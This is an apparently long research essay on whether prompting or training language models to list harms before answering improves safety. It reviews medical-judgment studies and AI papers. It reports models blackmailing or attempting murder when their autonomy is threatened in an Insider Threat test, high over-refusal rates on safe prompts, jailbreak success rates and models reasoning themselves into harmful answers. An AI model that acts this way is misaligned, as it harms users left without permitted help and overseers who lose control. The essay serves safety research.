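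Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested for this effect by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half also gave probabilities for appendicitis and two other conditions, which the first half should have counted under "none of the above". The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. In the second group, the three added conditions and the remaining "none of the above" came to 69%, and gastroenteritis averaged 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

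In this case the longer list may well have improved the doctors' judgment, since it stopped them from forgetting appendicitis. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking the alternatives to reduce overconfidence, but they want doctors to compare possibilities described at the same level of detail. A model that lists harms compares several specific dangers with the undescribed possibility that everything goes well.

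Reminding can't explain all of the effect. The researchers asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die within a year of leaving, live for one to ten years, or live for more than ten years. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%. Exactly one of the four must happen, so the answers should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. Reminding is an unlikely cause here because doctors already know that a patient might live for five years. When there were only two possible outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, medical students' answers added up to 99%.

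Another of their experiments most closely resembles a model deciding whether to refuse. They told 148 medical students about a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. Half read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other half read a sentence that also named four serious conditions, such as an infection inside the skull. In the first group, 20% recommended a head scan, compared with 32% in the second. Both groups read about the same patient, so the extra scans came from naming the conditions. A model that names several dangers might similarly choose the more cautious response, which is often a refusal.

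The students may have taken the longer sentence as a hint that the serious conditions deserved attention. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that such hints may contribute to the effect, but doubt that they explain all of it, because the Tel Aviv physicians knew that other doctors were judging other outcomes. A model that writes its own list gets no hints about particular harms, but the instruction to list harms might itself suggest that the request is suspicious.

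The distortion may be largest for harmless requests that sound alarming. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people at Stanford which course a student had taken, and asked for the probability that she was majoring in each of four social sciences. She had to be majoring in exactly one, but all except seven people gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The excess was larger for statistics and Western civilisation, which fit all four subjects fairly well, than for French literature or physics, which fit none of them well. Koehler and colleagues suggest that when the evidence for one possibility is strong, people look less carefully at the others. The word "overdose" fits poisoning, self-harm and a dangerous mistake about equally well, so it could make each look more probable, even though usually at most one is true.

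### When naming a harm makes it seem less likely

Unpacking doesn't always raise a probability estimate. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students about people such as Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Different students estimated how likely it was that Sarah hated some types of pet, "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". These questions are logically equivalent. Across all the items, the average estimate was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 44.6% with an untypical one such as horses.

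Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern. Typical examples made no difference to the estimate, and atypical ones lowered it. Support theory as it stood could not explain this. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people sometimes average the support for the examples instead of adding it, in which case a weak example lowers the estimate for the whole category. They also note that two supporters of the theory had predicted the original effect in three experiments and found it in two of them.

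The effect of a harm list may depend on what is in it and how the model uses it. If the model rates each harm separately and adds up the results, it will probably overestimate the risk, like the doctors in Redelmeier's experiments. If it writes the list and then forms a single impression of the request, adding a few far-fetched harms could make a harmful request seem safer than it is, and the model could become more willing to fulfil it.

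### What the list leaves out

A list can also draw attention away from whatever isn't on it. In 1968 the psychologist Norman Slamecka reported that people who memorised a set of words and were then shown some of them as reminders recalled fewer of the rest than people who were shown none. A common explanation is that the visible words keep coming back to mind and block the others.

People are also bad at noticing that a list is incomplete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked what share of failures each one caused. People who saw the full diagram put 7.8% under "all other problems". A different group saw the diagram with three branches removed. The first group had attributed 39.0% of failures to those branches, so the second group should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14.0% there.

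Kämmer and colleagues similarly expected that doctors might consider an uncommon diagnosis even less often if a diagnostic checklist omitted it. In their study, students whose checklist lacked the right diagnosis did no better than the controls. They also cite evidence that computer interpretations of ECGs can improve doctors' readings when the computer is right but lower their accuracy when it is wrong.

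This predicts that a few dramatic harms could keep a model from listing a dull but important one. After writing about poisoners and self-harm, it may stop before listing the danger of repeated doses. The car diagram evidence also suggests that a model can't be relied on to add the benefits of answering, even when there is room for them.

Slamecka's finding probably applies to models less well than the car diagram result does. A model can reread everything it has written, so it doesn't forget the way people do. But it can still fail to notice that something is missing, even with the whole list in view.

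### Asking for too many

Asking people to list more alternatives can backfire. Sanna and colleagues gave students an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students learned who had won, and some of these then had to list either two or ten ways the other side might have won. All the students estimated how likely the actual winner's victory would have seemed if they hadn't known the result.

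Students who didn't know who had won the war put the chances of the side they were asked about at 48%, on average. Those who knew the outcome but listed nothing gave the winner 58%, which is ordinary hindsight bias. Listing two ways the war could have gone differently lowered that to 54%, a difference that could easily be chance. Students asked to list ten gave the winner 68%, the highest estimate of any group, even though they had thought of the most alternatives.

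Sanna and colleagues think the students took the difficulty of listing other outcomes as evidence that there weren't many. Those asked for ten alternatives listed 8.8 on average and rated the task's difficulty 6 on a seven-point scale, while those asked for two rated it 3. In a follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), Sanna and Schwarz asked for twelve alternatives, and the bias grew again, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

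The wider evidence for such effects is mixed. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 263 studies in which people came up with few or many examples. The average effect was medium-sized, but they estimated that publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, had inflated it by up to a third. Only a third to a half of the effect seemed to come from how easy the task felt. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021) reports that when the best-known early experiment was repeated with 661 people, asking for more examples had no effect on their judgments.

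If models behaved like these students, asking for too many harms would make them less careful, because a model that struggled to find ten would conclude that the request was safe. I doubt this happens for the same reason as in people, because a model can produce ten harms fluently whether or not they are any good. There could still be a weaker effect if the model rereads its last few harms, finds them silly and takes the whole list less seriously. A developer could check by asking for two harms and for ten, and comparing how often the model complies with harmful requests.

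### More options and the default

Doctors sometimes respond to extra options by choosing none of them. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) asked family doctors whether they would prescribe a new drug to a patient with osteoarthritis. The share who prescribed anything was 19 percentage points lower when the doctors had two suitable drugs to choose from instead of one. A second drug hardly seems a reason to reject both, so some doctors most likely prescribed nothing to avoid a difficult choice between two similar drugs.

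The students in the head-scan experiment read about more diseases and did more, whereas these doctors had more treatments to choose from and did less. A harm list may create both situations, since each harm the model names suggests its own response. For the parent's question, the model could add a warning about combined products, ask how much the child has already had, leave out the figure or direct the parent to a poison centre. If choosing among these is hard, the model may do whatever it does by default.

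A cautious model may refuse by default, so over-refusal would rise. A model trained above all to be helpful may instead give its usual answer regardless of the list. The same effect could therefore push two models in opposite directions, and a developer would need to know how each behaves without a list to predict what a list will do.

### Early or late

General practitioners may benefit more from a list of possible diagnoses when they see it early. Kostopoulou and colleagues (2015) had 297 of them diagnose nine simulated patients. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. Another group gave a diagnosis first, then saw a list of others they could not yet rule out. The early list raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points compared with no list (odds ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). The late list made no clear difference (odds ratio 1.10, interval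 0.88 to 1.37). The two intervals overlap a good deal, so the trial is stronger evidence that an early list helps than that it helps more than a late one.

Earlier research had suggested the same. Kämmer and colleagues cite studies in which doctors who thought of several possibilities early then asked patients more questions, and in which doctors who considered a diagnosis only late were less likely to recognise it even when new findings supported it. The doctors in Iowa who read their cards aloud after settling on a diagnosis also hardly ever changed it.

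This supports putting a harm list before the answer, when the model has not yet committed to a draft. But an early list has more influence whether it is good or bad, so exaggerated harms on it will also do more damage. Ri and colleagues could also often predict a refusal from a model's internal state at the start of its reasoning trace. If that state largely settles the decision, even a list written before the answer is more like the late suggestions.

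### Do language models show these effects?

Anchoring, at least, occurs in language models. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, first released in late 2024, Lou and Sun added biased hints to questions and found that the models' answers shifted with the hints. Step-by-step reasoning, telling the model to ignore the hint and asking it to reflect on its answer were not enough to prevent this. They concluded that a model needs hints from several angles so that no single one dominates. This fits Hirt and Markman's finding that a second explanation undoes the bias from the first.

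The researchers supplied the hints in that study, and a model may respond differently to a list it wrote itself. The closest evidence on safety comes from Kousar and colleagues' checklist of things to verify before approving a dose. The checklist made GPT-5.4-mini stop approving prohibited doses but also made it much less accurate overall, as one would expect if naming possible problems led the model to give them more weight. But the checklist also told the model to look for missing information, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

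The predictions about unpacking, omitted items, long lists and defaults are extrapolated from people and need direct tests on models. To test unpacking, a researcher could give a model the same harmless requests in three versions. In the first, the model would estimate the probability that its answer will cause harm. In the second, it would name three specific harms before estimating, and in the third, three harms and three benefits. If unpacking distorts the model's judgment, the estimates should rise from the first version to the second and fall back in the third. The researcher would also need to run all three versions on harmful requests. If listing benefits lowered those estimates too, it would only have made the model less cautious.

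## Models trained to list harms

In *InvThink*, released in October 2025 and revised in 2026, Kim and colleagues directly tested harm listing both as a prompt and as a training method. No other group seems to have published a comparable test since. Their models gave much safer answers to harmful requests, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the lists.

### From the teacher's list to the student's

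Training starts from about 30,000 conversations in a public safety dataset, each with a request and a response. For each request, a stronger teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lists the harms an answer could cause, 2.4 on average. It then analyses their consequences and sets constraints that would avoid them, which Kim and colleagues call mitigations. Finally, it writes a safe answer that follows the constraints.

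In an example from an earlier version of Kim and colleagues' work, a user asks how to get a large number of opioid prescriptions by going to several doctors. The dataset's original response is that this is possible, but that it counts as "doctor shopping" and is illegal. According to the teacher, confirming that it is possible could encourage the user, explaining the rules gives away information about how doctor shopping works, and a flat refusal misses a chance to help. The new answer refuses, recommends a healthcare professional and mentions support for pain and drug use.

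The list includes a harm of refusing, which such lists can easily omit, and the new answer is more useful to someone in pain. But the original response was hardly dangerous, and a model that learns to treat "this is illegal" as harmful information may well become overcautious about ordinary legal questions.

The student, a smaller model, then learns to imitate everything the teacher wrote. If x is the request, z is the list with its consequences and mitigations, and y is the answer, fine-tuning minimises

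loss = −log p(z, y | x) = −log p(z | x) − log p(y | x, z).

The loss is high when the student assigns low probability to the teacher's words. The first term on the right trains the student to write the teacher's list, and the second trains it to write the teacher's answer given that list. Neither term measures whether the harms are realistic, so the student learns to copy the teacher's exaggerations as well as its insights.

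Reinforcement learning follows, on a fifth of the data. The student writes four complete outputs for each request, and an automatic moderation tool scores each final answer for risk in several categories. The reward is

R(y) = 1 − (the highest risk score in any category).

Training makes outputs that score above the average of the four more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the student close to its fine-tuned version.

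Suppose an honest answer to the parent's paracetamol question gets a risk score of 0.10 for self-harm and lower scores in every other category, for a reward of 0.90. A refusal might score 0.01 in every category, for a reward of 0.99. These numbers are invented, but the reward has no term for helpfulness, so it doesn't penalize leaving the parent without an answer.

### Scores on three tests

TRIDENT contains 2,652 harmful requests in finance, law and medicine that would breach professional codes of conduct. Three judge models rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and lower is better. Kim and colleagues report these scores for three small models, with the average of the three.

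| Method | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 3.15 | 3.38 | 3.12 | 3.22 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 3.23 | 3.50 | 2.91 | 3.21 |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 2.82 | 2.64 | 2.39 | 2.62 |
| Harm-listing prompt | 2.38 | 2.17 | 2.02 | 2.19 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.49 | 2.11 | 1.95 | 2.18 |
| Harm-listing fine-tuning | 2.22 | 1.71 | 1.58 | 1.84 |
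| Ordinary fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 2.17 | 1.87 | 1.62 | 1.89 |
| Harm-listing fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.57 |

Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference on average, so writing more before answering isn't enough. A reminder to be safe had a little under three fifths of the effect of the harm-listing prompt. Kim and colleagues report that the two prompts used similar numbers of tokens, so length probably doesn't explain the rest. The harm-listing prompt also did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on 30,000 examples, even though it is just an instruction that anyone can paste in.

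The headline figure is a 32% reduction in harmfulness. Kim and colleagues describe this in one place as a gain over a fine-tuned baseline, but it matches the fall from 3.22 to 2.19, which compares the harm-listing prompt with no instruction at all. Harm-listing fine-tuning scored 16% lower than ordinary fine-tuning. (The Kim and colleagues project page gives slightly different averages for the prompts, 3.12, 2.53 and 2.17, but they tell the same story.)

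SafetyBench consists of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety. Qwen3-8B answered 76% correctly with no instruction, 83% with step-by-step reasoning, 84% with a reminder and 85% with harm listing. Listing harms was therefore only slightly better than step-by-step reasoning or a reminder. The gains from listing varied by subject, from 15.8% for illegal activities and 12.5% for physical health to 2.4% for offensiveness. This fits the idea that listing helps most when identifying a harm takes some reasoning, since offensive language is usually obvious. However, SafetyBench only tests whether a model can pick the safe option from a list, which is easier than writing a safe answer.

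In the remaining test, Insider Threat, a model works in a simulated company and faces a threat to its autonomy or a conflict over its goals. The judges count how often it does something harmful, such as blackmail. The three small models did so in 4% to 7% of trials with no instruction and in 2% or 3% with the harm-listing prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning lowered the rate to 1% or 2%. After harm-listing fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the models never did anything harmful, though zero in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of 3%.

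Larger commercial models had more room for improvement. Gemini models attempted blackmail or murder in roughly 35% to 55% of trials with no instruction or with step-by-step reasoning, and in fewer than 10% with the harm-listing prompt. Harm listing may suit this kind of task particularly well because the model only has to judge its own planned action, not guess a stranger's intentions, and refusing to blackmail people doesn't make an assistant less useful.

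### How much of the gain comes from listing?

Most of the gain from training on TRIDENT doesn't depend on listing harms. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.17 points, and harm-listing fine-tuning lowered it by 1.54, so ordinary fine-tuning achieved 76% of the improvement. The share was the same for Qwen2.5-7B and 71% for Gemma-7B.

Even the last quarter can't all be attributed to listing, because the two training sets differ in their answers as well as their traces. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the dataset's original responses, such as the explanation of doctor shopping, whereas harm-listing fine-tuning uses the teacher's more careful ones. A researcher could isolate the effect of the lists by training a third student on the teacher's answers with the lists deleted. Kim and colleagues accept that future work has to separate the effect of the teacher's knowledge from that of the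 listing.

The latest version of *InvThink* includes a more direct comparison, in which Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on traces that listed either harms or goals and found no difference in safety. If listing harms were responsible for the gain, the models trained on harm lists should have been safer. But the test may have been too easy to show a difference, because fine-tuning on harm lists can reduce harmful compliance to zero, and fine-tuning on goals may have done the same. Kim and colleagues conclude that the balance between safety and helpfulness depends on the reinforcement learning rather than on what the fine-tuning traces list.

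They also repeated the training of Qwen3-8B with a different teacher, gpt-oss-safeguard, which did worse than Gemini on SafetyBench and TRIDENT.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | TRIDENT (lower is better) | SafetyBench (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.95 | 82% |
| Harm lists from gpt-oss-safeguard | 1.67 | 82% |
| Harm lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.58 | 87% |
| Ordinary, then reinforcement learning | 1.62 | 85% |
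| gpt-oss-safeguard lists, then reinforcement learning | 1.43 | 84% |
| Gemini lists, then reinforcement learning | 1.22 | 89% |

Kim and colleagues call their method "teacher-agnostic" because the student improved over the untrained model with either teacher. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, however, the method's advantage with the weaker teacher disappears on SafetyBench and shrinks on TRIDENT. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from Gemini's ability to identify what is dangerous, much as a ready-made list helped medical students when it contained the right diagnosis.

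Gemini 2.5 Pro was a teacher as well as one of the three judges, so it might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. But students trained by gpt-oss-safeguard instead still beat ordinary fine-tuning on TRIDENT, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The judges' scores also correlated fairly well, at 0.82. Kim and colleagues nevertheless recommend that future tests use judges that played no part in the training.

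### Bare lists, long lists and strong models

A list of harms may do little unless something connects it to the answer. In the kitchen chemistry example, Qwen3-8B gave a safe answer only when the list also covered consequences. When Kim and colleagues added mitigations, the model gave instructions for a baking soda volcano. They conclude that listing harms alone frequently fails to prevent unsafe answers, but the published comparison follows only one request.

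The mitigations in that example also go well beyond listing harms. One tells the model to refuse harmful instructions and suggest safe experiments instead, such as the volcano. This more or less settles the answer before the model writes it. That may be why mitigations help, since the medical students who wrote down the right diagnosis and then chose a different one had no such step. But a developer who asks only for possible harms shouldn't expect the scores that Kim and colleagues obtained with all three parts.

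Kim and colleagues varied the number of paths to failure that a model had to consider, and found little or no benefit beyond seven. Models with up to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) gained little beyond five paths, and those with 7 to 14 billion benefited from up to seven. The largest, with 32 to 72 billion, did best with five to seven and then got slightly worse, perhaps because later paths were far-fetched or distracted the model from better ones. These results give developers no reason to ask for as many as twenty, but the decline was too slight to show that asking for too many harms backfires in models as asking for too many alternatives did in Sanna's students.

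The choice of prompt made little difference to the strongest OpenAI models' scores. Kim and colleagues convert TRIDENT scores to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means harmless. GPT-5 mini, o3 and GPT-5 all scored about 70 to 73 with step-by-step reasoning, a safety reminder or harm listing. Claude models mostly scored 70 to 75 with any of the prompts, although Claude Opus 4.1 reached 77 with harm listing. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved much more, from 63 with step-by-step reasoning to 68 with a reminder and 75 with harm listing.

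The OpenAI models had room to improve, since a score of 72 is equivalent to a harmfulness of about 2.1 out of 5, but writing a list didn't help them improve. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may be different in newer ones.

Kim and colleagues suspect that larger models have more unused knowledge of harms. If so, the advantage of listing harms should grow with model size. It did in the Gemma 3 family, where the safety score rose by 9.0 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size with harm listing, and by 4.9 with a safety reminder. In the two Qwen families, the score rose slightly faster with the reminder than with listing (5.8 versus 4.7 points for Qwen2.5, and 4.4 versus 4.0 for Qwen3). Harm listing had the highest score at nearly every size, but its lead over the reminder didn't widen with size in the Qwen families.

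### Only harmful requests

Every request in TRIDENT is harmful, so the falling scores can't distinguish better discrimination from a lower threshold.

Kim and colleagues checked whether their training damaged general ability. On four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge, Qwen3-8B averaged 61% before training, 56% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 63% after harm-listing fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run. The tests also can't detect over-refusal, because questions such as geometry problems don't look harmful enough to trigger it.

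The latest version of *InvThink* measures over-refusal using the XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are safe. Qwen2.5-7B refused 98% of them after harm-listing fine-tuning alone, and Qwen3-8B refused 36.1% after reinforcement learning. Because these are different models, the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning fixed the over-refusal. A model that refuses more than a third of safe prompts would also still annoy many people.

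Kim and colleagues then tried a reward that subtracts 0.3 whenever the model refuses a prompt that a safety judge considers safe. In the paracetamol example, this would cut the reward for refusing from 0.99 to 0.69, well below the reward for the honest answer. But the over-refusal rate fell only from 36.1% to 32.0%. This may be partly because training compares four outputs to the same request. If all four refuse, they all lose 0.3 and the model has no better output to learn from. The safety judge may also misclassify some of the alarming prompts as unsafe, and refusing those would carry no penalty.

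### A verdict instead of a list

A model may not need a list if it can already identify a request as harmful. In *R1-ACT*, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models directly whether requests were harmful. Reasoning models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as ordinary chatbots could, yet they often fulfilled the harmful ones.

The researchers then told four reasoning models to decide whether each request was harmful or benign before responding. The share of harmful requests fulfilled fell from 80.2% to 54.6% for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and from 82.7% to 51.0% for an 8-billion-parameter version. For two models that already had some safety training, it fell from 71.4% to 44.7% and from 72.6% to 37.2%. So asking for a verdict without a list of harms can prevent many harmful answers, although two of the models still fulfilled more than half of the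 harmful requests. The experiment shares TRIDENT's weakness of measuring safety only on harmful requests.

To get more reliable results, In and colleagues included the verdict in the training data. Each reasoning trace restates the request and then gives a one-sentence assessment, written by GPT-4o, of whether it is harmful. If the request is harmful, the trace ends with a fixed sentence saying, in effect, that it needs no further consideration, and the example contains no answer. If the request is harmless, the assessment explains why, the trace works on the answer, and a full answer follows.

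This last feature is an advantage over harm listing, because an assessment can include reasons to answer. Hirt and Markman's baseball fans lowered their exaggerated estimates only after considering a plausible alternative, and "this is a worried parent's question" is one such alternative. But harmless requests make up only about a tenth of the data. The mix is 900 harmful and 100 harmless examples according to In and colleagues, and 859 and 100 according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

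Training also takes little compute. Examples average 171 tokens, compared with 1,052 in SafeChain, an earlier dataset of safe reasoning, and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model takes 90 minutes on one graphics card. In and colleagues report that the trained models did better than earlier methods at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Ri and colleagues later tested the method independently.

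### Adding the benefits

*SafetyAnalyst* (2024) uses a language model to produce a branching diagram of both the harms and the benefits of fulfilling a request. The system gives each feature of the diagram a weight and adds up the results to label the request safe or unsafe. The benefit of informing a parent can therefore count in favour of answering, and the harm from an unlikely poisoner can count for less than the harm from a misread label. Because the weights are explicit, a developer can see why the system objected to a request and adjust the system.

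*SafetyAnalyst* performs competitively with other moderation systems but takes longer to run, because it has to generate the whole diagram. It also only sorts requests, so labelling the paracetamol question "safe" doesn't add a warning about repeated doses to the answer.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains a model to write out the user's underlying intent before labeling the request harmful or harmless. For some of the training examples, a teacher model receives the correct label and writes reasoning that leads to it, with instructions not to reveal that it knew the label. A student model can learn from these examples what a good justification looks like, but it is less clear that it learns to reach the right label without being given it.

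### Training on consequences

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) provide the best-controlled comparison of different kinds of safety reasoning in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*. They argue that models react too much to how a request sounds and too little to the consequences of answering it. A model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process, a harmless programming task, but help with a dangerous request phrased in polite academic language.

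Wu and colleagues wrote 600 requests that vary the two things separately, concentrating on the mismatches. They then fine-tuned two models on three sets of examples drawn from the same pool of prompts: one with reasoning about consequences, one with general safety reasoning, and one with answers only. They made the answers-only set by deleting the reasoning from the general safety set, so those two sets differ only in whether they include the reasoning.

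| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful compliance | Qwen2.5-7B: over-refusal | Mistral-7B: harmful compliance | Mistral-7B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 26.0% | 70.1% | 17.3% |
| Answers only | 14.8% | 68.8% | 8.7% | 74.2% |
| General safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 24.6% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 20.0% | 51.3% |

Harmful compliance here is the percentage of harmful but innocent-sounding requests that a model answers, and over-refusal is the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that it refuses. Their sum roughly measures how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Lower is better, and a model that always refuses or always answers scores 100. Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.6 before training, 83.6 after training on answers only, 74.5 with general safety reasoning and 69.9 with reasoning about consequences. Mistral-7B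 followed the same pattern, scoring 87.4, 82.9, 77.5 and 71.3.

Training on answers alone therefore did little more than make the models refuse. Adding reasoning made them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which is good evidence that it helps to have a model think about safety before it answers. Reasoning about consequences helped even more, but a much larger model wrote those examples, so the extra gain may come from their quality rather than their focus on consequences.

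The training still sharply lowered the models' thresholds for refusing. Wu and colleagues present their method as a way to reduce over-refusal. It does so compared with the other two training sets, but compared with no training it doubled Qwen2.5-7B's over-refusal rate and tripled Mistral-7B's. The effect was milder on XSTest, where Qwen2.5-7B even fulfilled more requests than before, 70.6% instead of 65.6%.

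Wu and colleagues also tested prompting without any training. Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled 6.3% of a set of plainly harmful requests when told to think about consequences, 7.7% with a general safety prompt and 35.3% with neither. On XSTest, it fulfilled 50.0% with the consequences prompt, 45.7% with the safety prompt and 65.6% with neither. The consequences prompt did slightly better than the safety prompt on both sets, but either prompt made the model noticeably less helpful.

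An instruction to list harms presupposes that there are some, and a fluent model will always find a few. If the model instead thinks about the consequences of explaining how to stop a Python process, it can conclude that nothing bad would follow.

### Reasoning from guidelines and policies

Developers can also tell a model what to think about. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, gave GPT-4o guidelines for reasoning about illegal requests, such as breaking the problem into steps and considering several approaches. Some versions of the guidelines also covered the user's intent, role-playing or cultural sensitivity. They kept only outputs that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. They then trained student models on these outputs without showing them the guidelines, so that the students would reason this way unprompted.

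In 8-billion-parameter models, training to list harms and refusal training, in which a model learns only to say sorry, both nearly eliminated compliance with plain illegal requests. The model trained to list harms complied less often with disguised requests. When attackers put a request in the past tense, it complied 17% of the time, compared with 50% for the refusal-trained model. When they added persuasive arguments, the rates were 44% and 92%.

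After this training, the model still answered 92% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 95% for a standard Llama 3 model of the same size. The mix of training data may be part of the reason. The larger dataset had 30,000 ordinary helpful examples and 5,000 illegal requests, or six harmless examples for each harmful one, whereas R1-ACT has about nine harmful examples for each harmless one.

Wang and colleagues also offer weak evidence that models have safety knowledge they don't use. They let refusal-trained models answer each disguised request up to 128 times and counted an attack as a failure if even one answer was safe. Attacks succeeded far less often on this measure. But a model that refuses at random 5% of the time has a more than 99% chance of refusing at least once in 128 attempts, so attacks could fail on this measure even if the model had no such knowledge. The evidence from In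 and colleagues is stronger because their models could identify the harmful requests when asked.

Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments suggests that a harm list may need a rule for using it. They trained one model to reason in steps, a second to also rate the safety of each step, and a third to do both and use the lowest rating to decide its answer. Given a well-known family of jailbreaks (prompts that try to persuade a model to ignore its safety training), the three models complied 30.0%, 11.0% and 4.5% of the time, respectively. The second model, which had no rule for using its ratings, sometimes gave its own reasoning a safety score of zero and then answered anyway. Like the rule, Kim and colleagues' mitigations turn a concern into an instruction.

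Naming the right danger helped even more. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the successful attacks of one kind relied on invented roles or scenarios, so they added a guideline about role-playing to the prompt. The guideline cut compliance with these attacks from 58% to 4% in their 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, but only from 94% to 84% in the refusal-trained model of the same size. Like giving the medical students a list that includes the right diagnosis, this method requires knowing the answer in advance. The researchers could write the guideline only because they had already seen the attacks succeed.

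Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason from a written safety policy. STAR-1 applies the idea to smaller models. The policy provides information that a model listing harms would otherwise have to know already, including which risky-sounding requests are acceptable. OpenAI trained models such as o3 this way, so they may already do something similar to listing harms without being asked. That could explain why they scored the same on TRIDENT whether or not Kim and colleagues asked them to list harms, but nobody has tested this explanation.

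Some methods spread the assessment through the reasoning instead of putting it at the start. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to mark each step of its reasoning as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. On Llama 3 8B, this training cut the success rate of an automated attack that keeps rewording a harmful request from 52% to 1%. Simpler fine-tuning on safety examples cut it to 2%, so marking each step added almost nothing for that model. The marking clearly helped a Mistral model, where the attack succeeded 11% of the time after training with marking and 46% after the simpler fine-tuning.

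More recent work has begun to evaluate the reasoning as well as the answer. *Beyond Safe Answers* (September 2026) uses GPT-4o to judge the safety of the reasoning trace and the final answer separately. It also tests whether models still comply with harmless requests.

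## Whether the list changes the answer

A model may give a harmful answer because it failed to identify the harm, because it identified the harm but disregarded it, or because it was already set to answer before it wrote anything. Listing harms first directly fixes only the first problem. A model that disregards the harms it identifies can disregard a longer list too, and if it was already set to answer, the list comes too late to change that.

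Suppose a model lists the danger of repeated doses, but its answer to the parent covers only single doses. The model may have rated the listed danger as too unlikely to matter, or the list may have had no effect on the answer. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an experiment on the reasoning itself.

### Harms that a model notices and dismisses

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) reports that when reasoning models reason their way into fulfilling a harmful request, they have correctly identified it as harmful in their traces more than 85% of the time.

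*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) scored how strongly models leaned towards refusing at each step of their reasoning. In several partly safety-trained models, the score stayed about as high as in well-trained chat models for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the fixed markers that end it. A harm list adds text before that drop, so it's not clear that listing harms would prevent it.

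Developers can at least count such failures. *Mind the GAP* (2026) studies agents (models that act through software tools) and flags cases in which an agent mentions a risk in its reasoning but takes the forbidden action anyway. A similar count for harm lists would show how often a model names the relevant harm and then causes it. But the method looks for set phrases, so it can miss a risk that the model describes in unusual words.

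Developers could also reward models for acting on their reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) includes a scoring guide for a judge that compares a model's reasoning with its answer. An answer that contradicts the reasoning loses 0.4 of a possible 1.0 points. The reward that Kim and colleagues use has no such check. But a model could earn full marks from this kind of judge by choosing its answer first and then writing reasoning to match. A list that agrees with the answer may therefore have had no influence on it.

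### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

Ri and colleagues looked for early decisions in four open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model responded to 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless requests, and four automatic classifiers judged whether it had refused. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the refusals from the numbers that make up the model's internal state at the first token of the trace. They tested the probe only on requests it hadn't trained on.

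The probe's score of 0.84 to 0.95 is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gave a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen request that the model refused than to a randomly chosen one that it answered. When the probe classified each request as refused or answered, its accuracy was 76% to 88%, with refusals and answers weighted equally.

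The first word of the trace doesn't explain this, because a probe given only that word did little better than chance. Ri and colleagues also trained probes on 20 points in the request. Predictions were weak over most of the request and improved sharply near its end, so the model seems to form a leaning as it finishes reading.

The model reads the instruction to list harms along with the request, so even before it lists any, the instruction could make it less likely to comply. Harmful compliance would then fall even if the list itself had no effect, which complicates the evidence for harm-listing prompts.

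The reasoning may still affect the answer even if the model's early state predicts that answer well. A teacher may know in September which pupils will pass in June, but the pupils still have to learn the material. Likewise, the early state may only reflect that a request is about nerve agents, and the reasoning may then reliably lead the model to refuse. Researchers can find out whether the reasoning matters only by interfering with it.

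### Cutting the reasoning short

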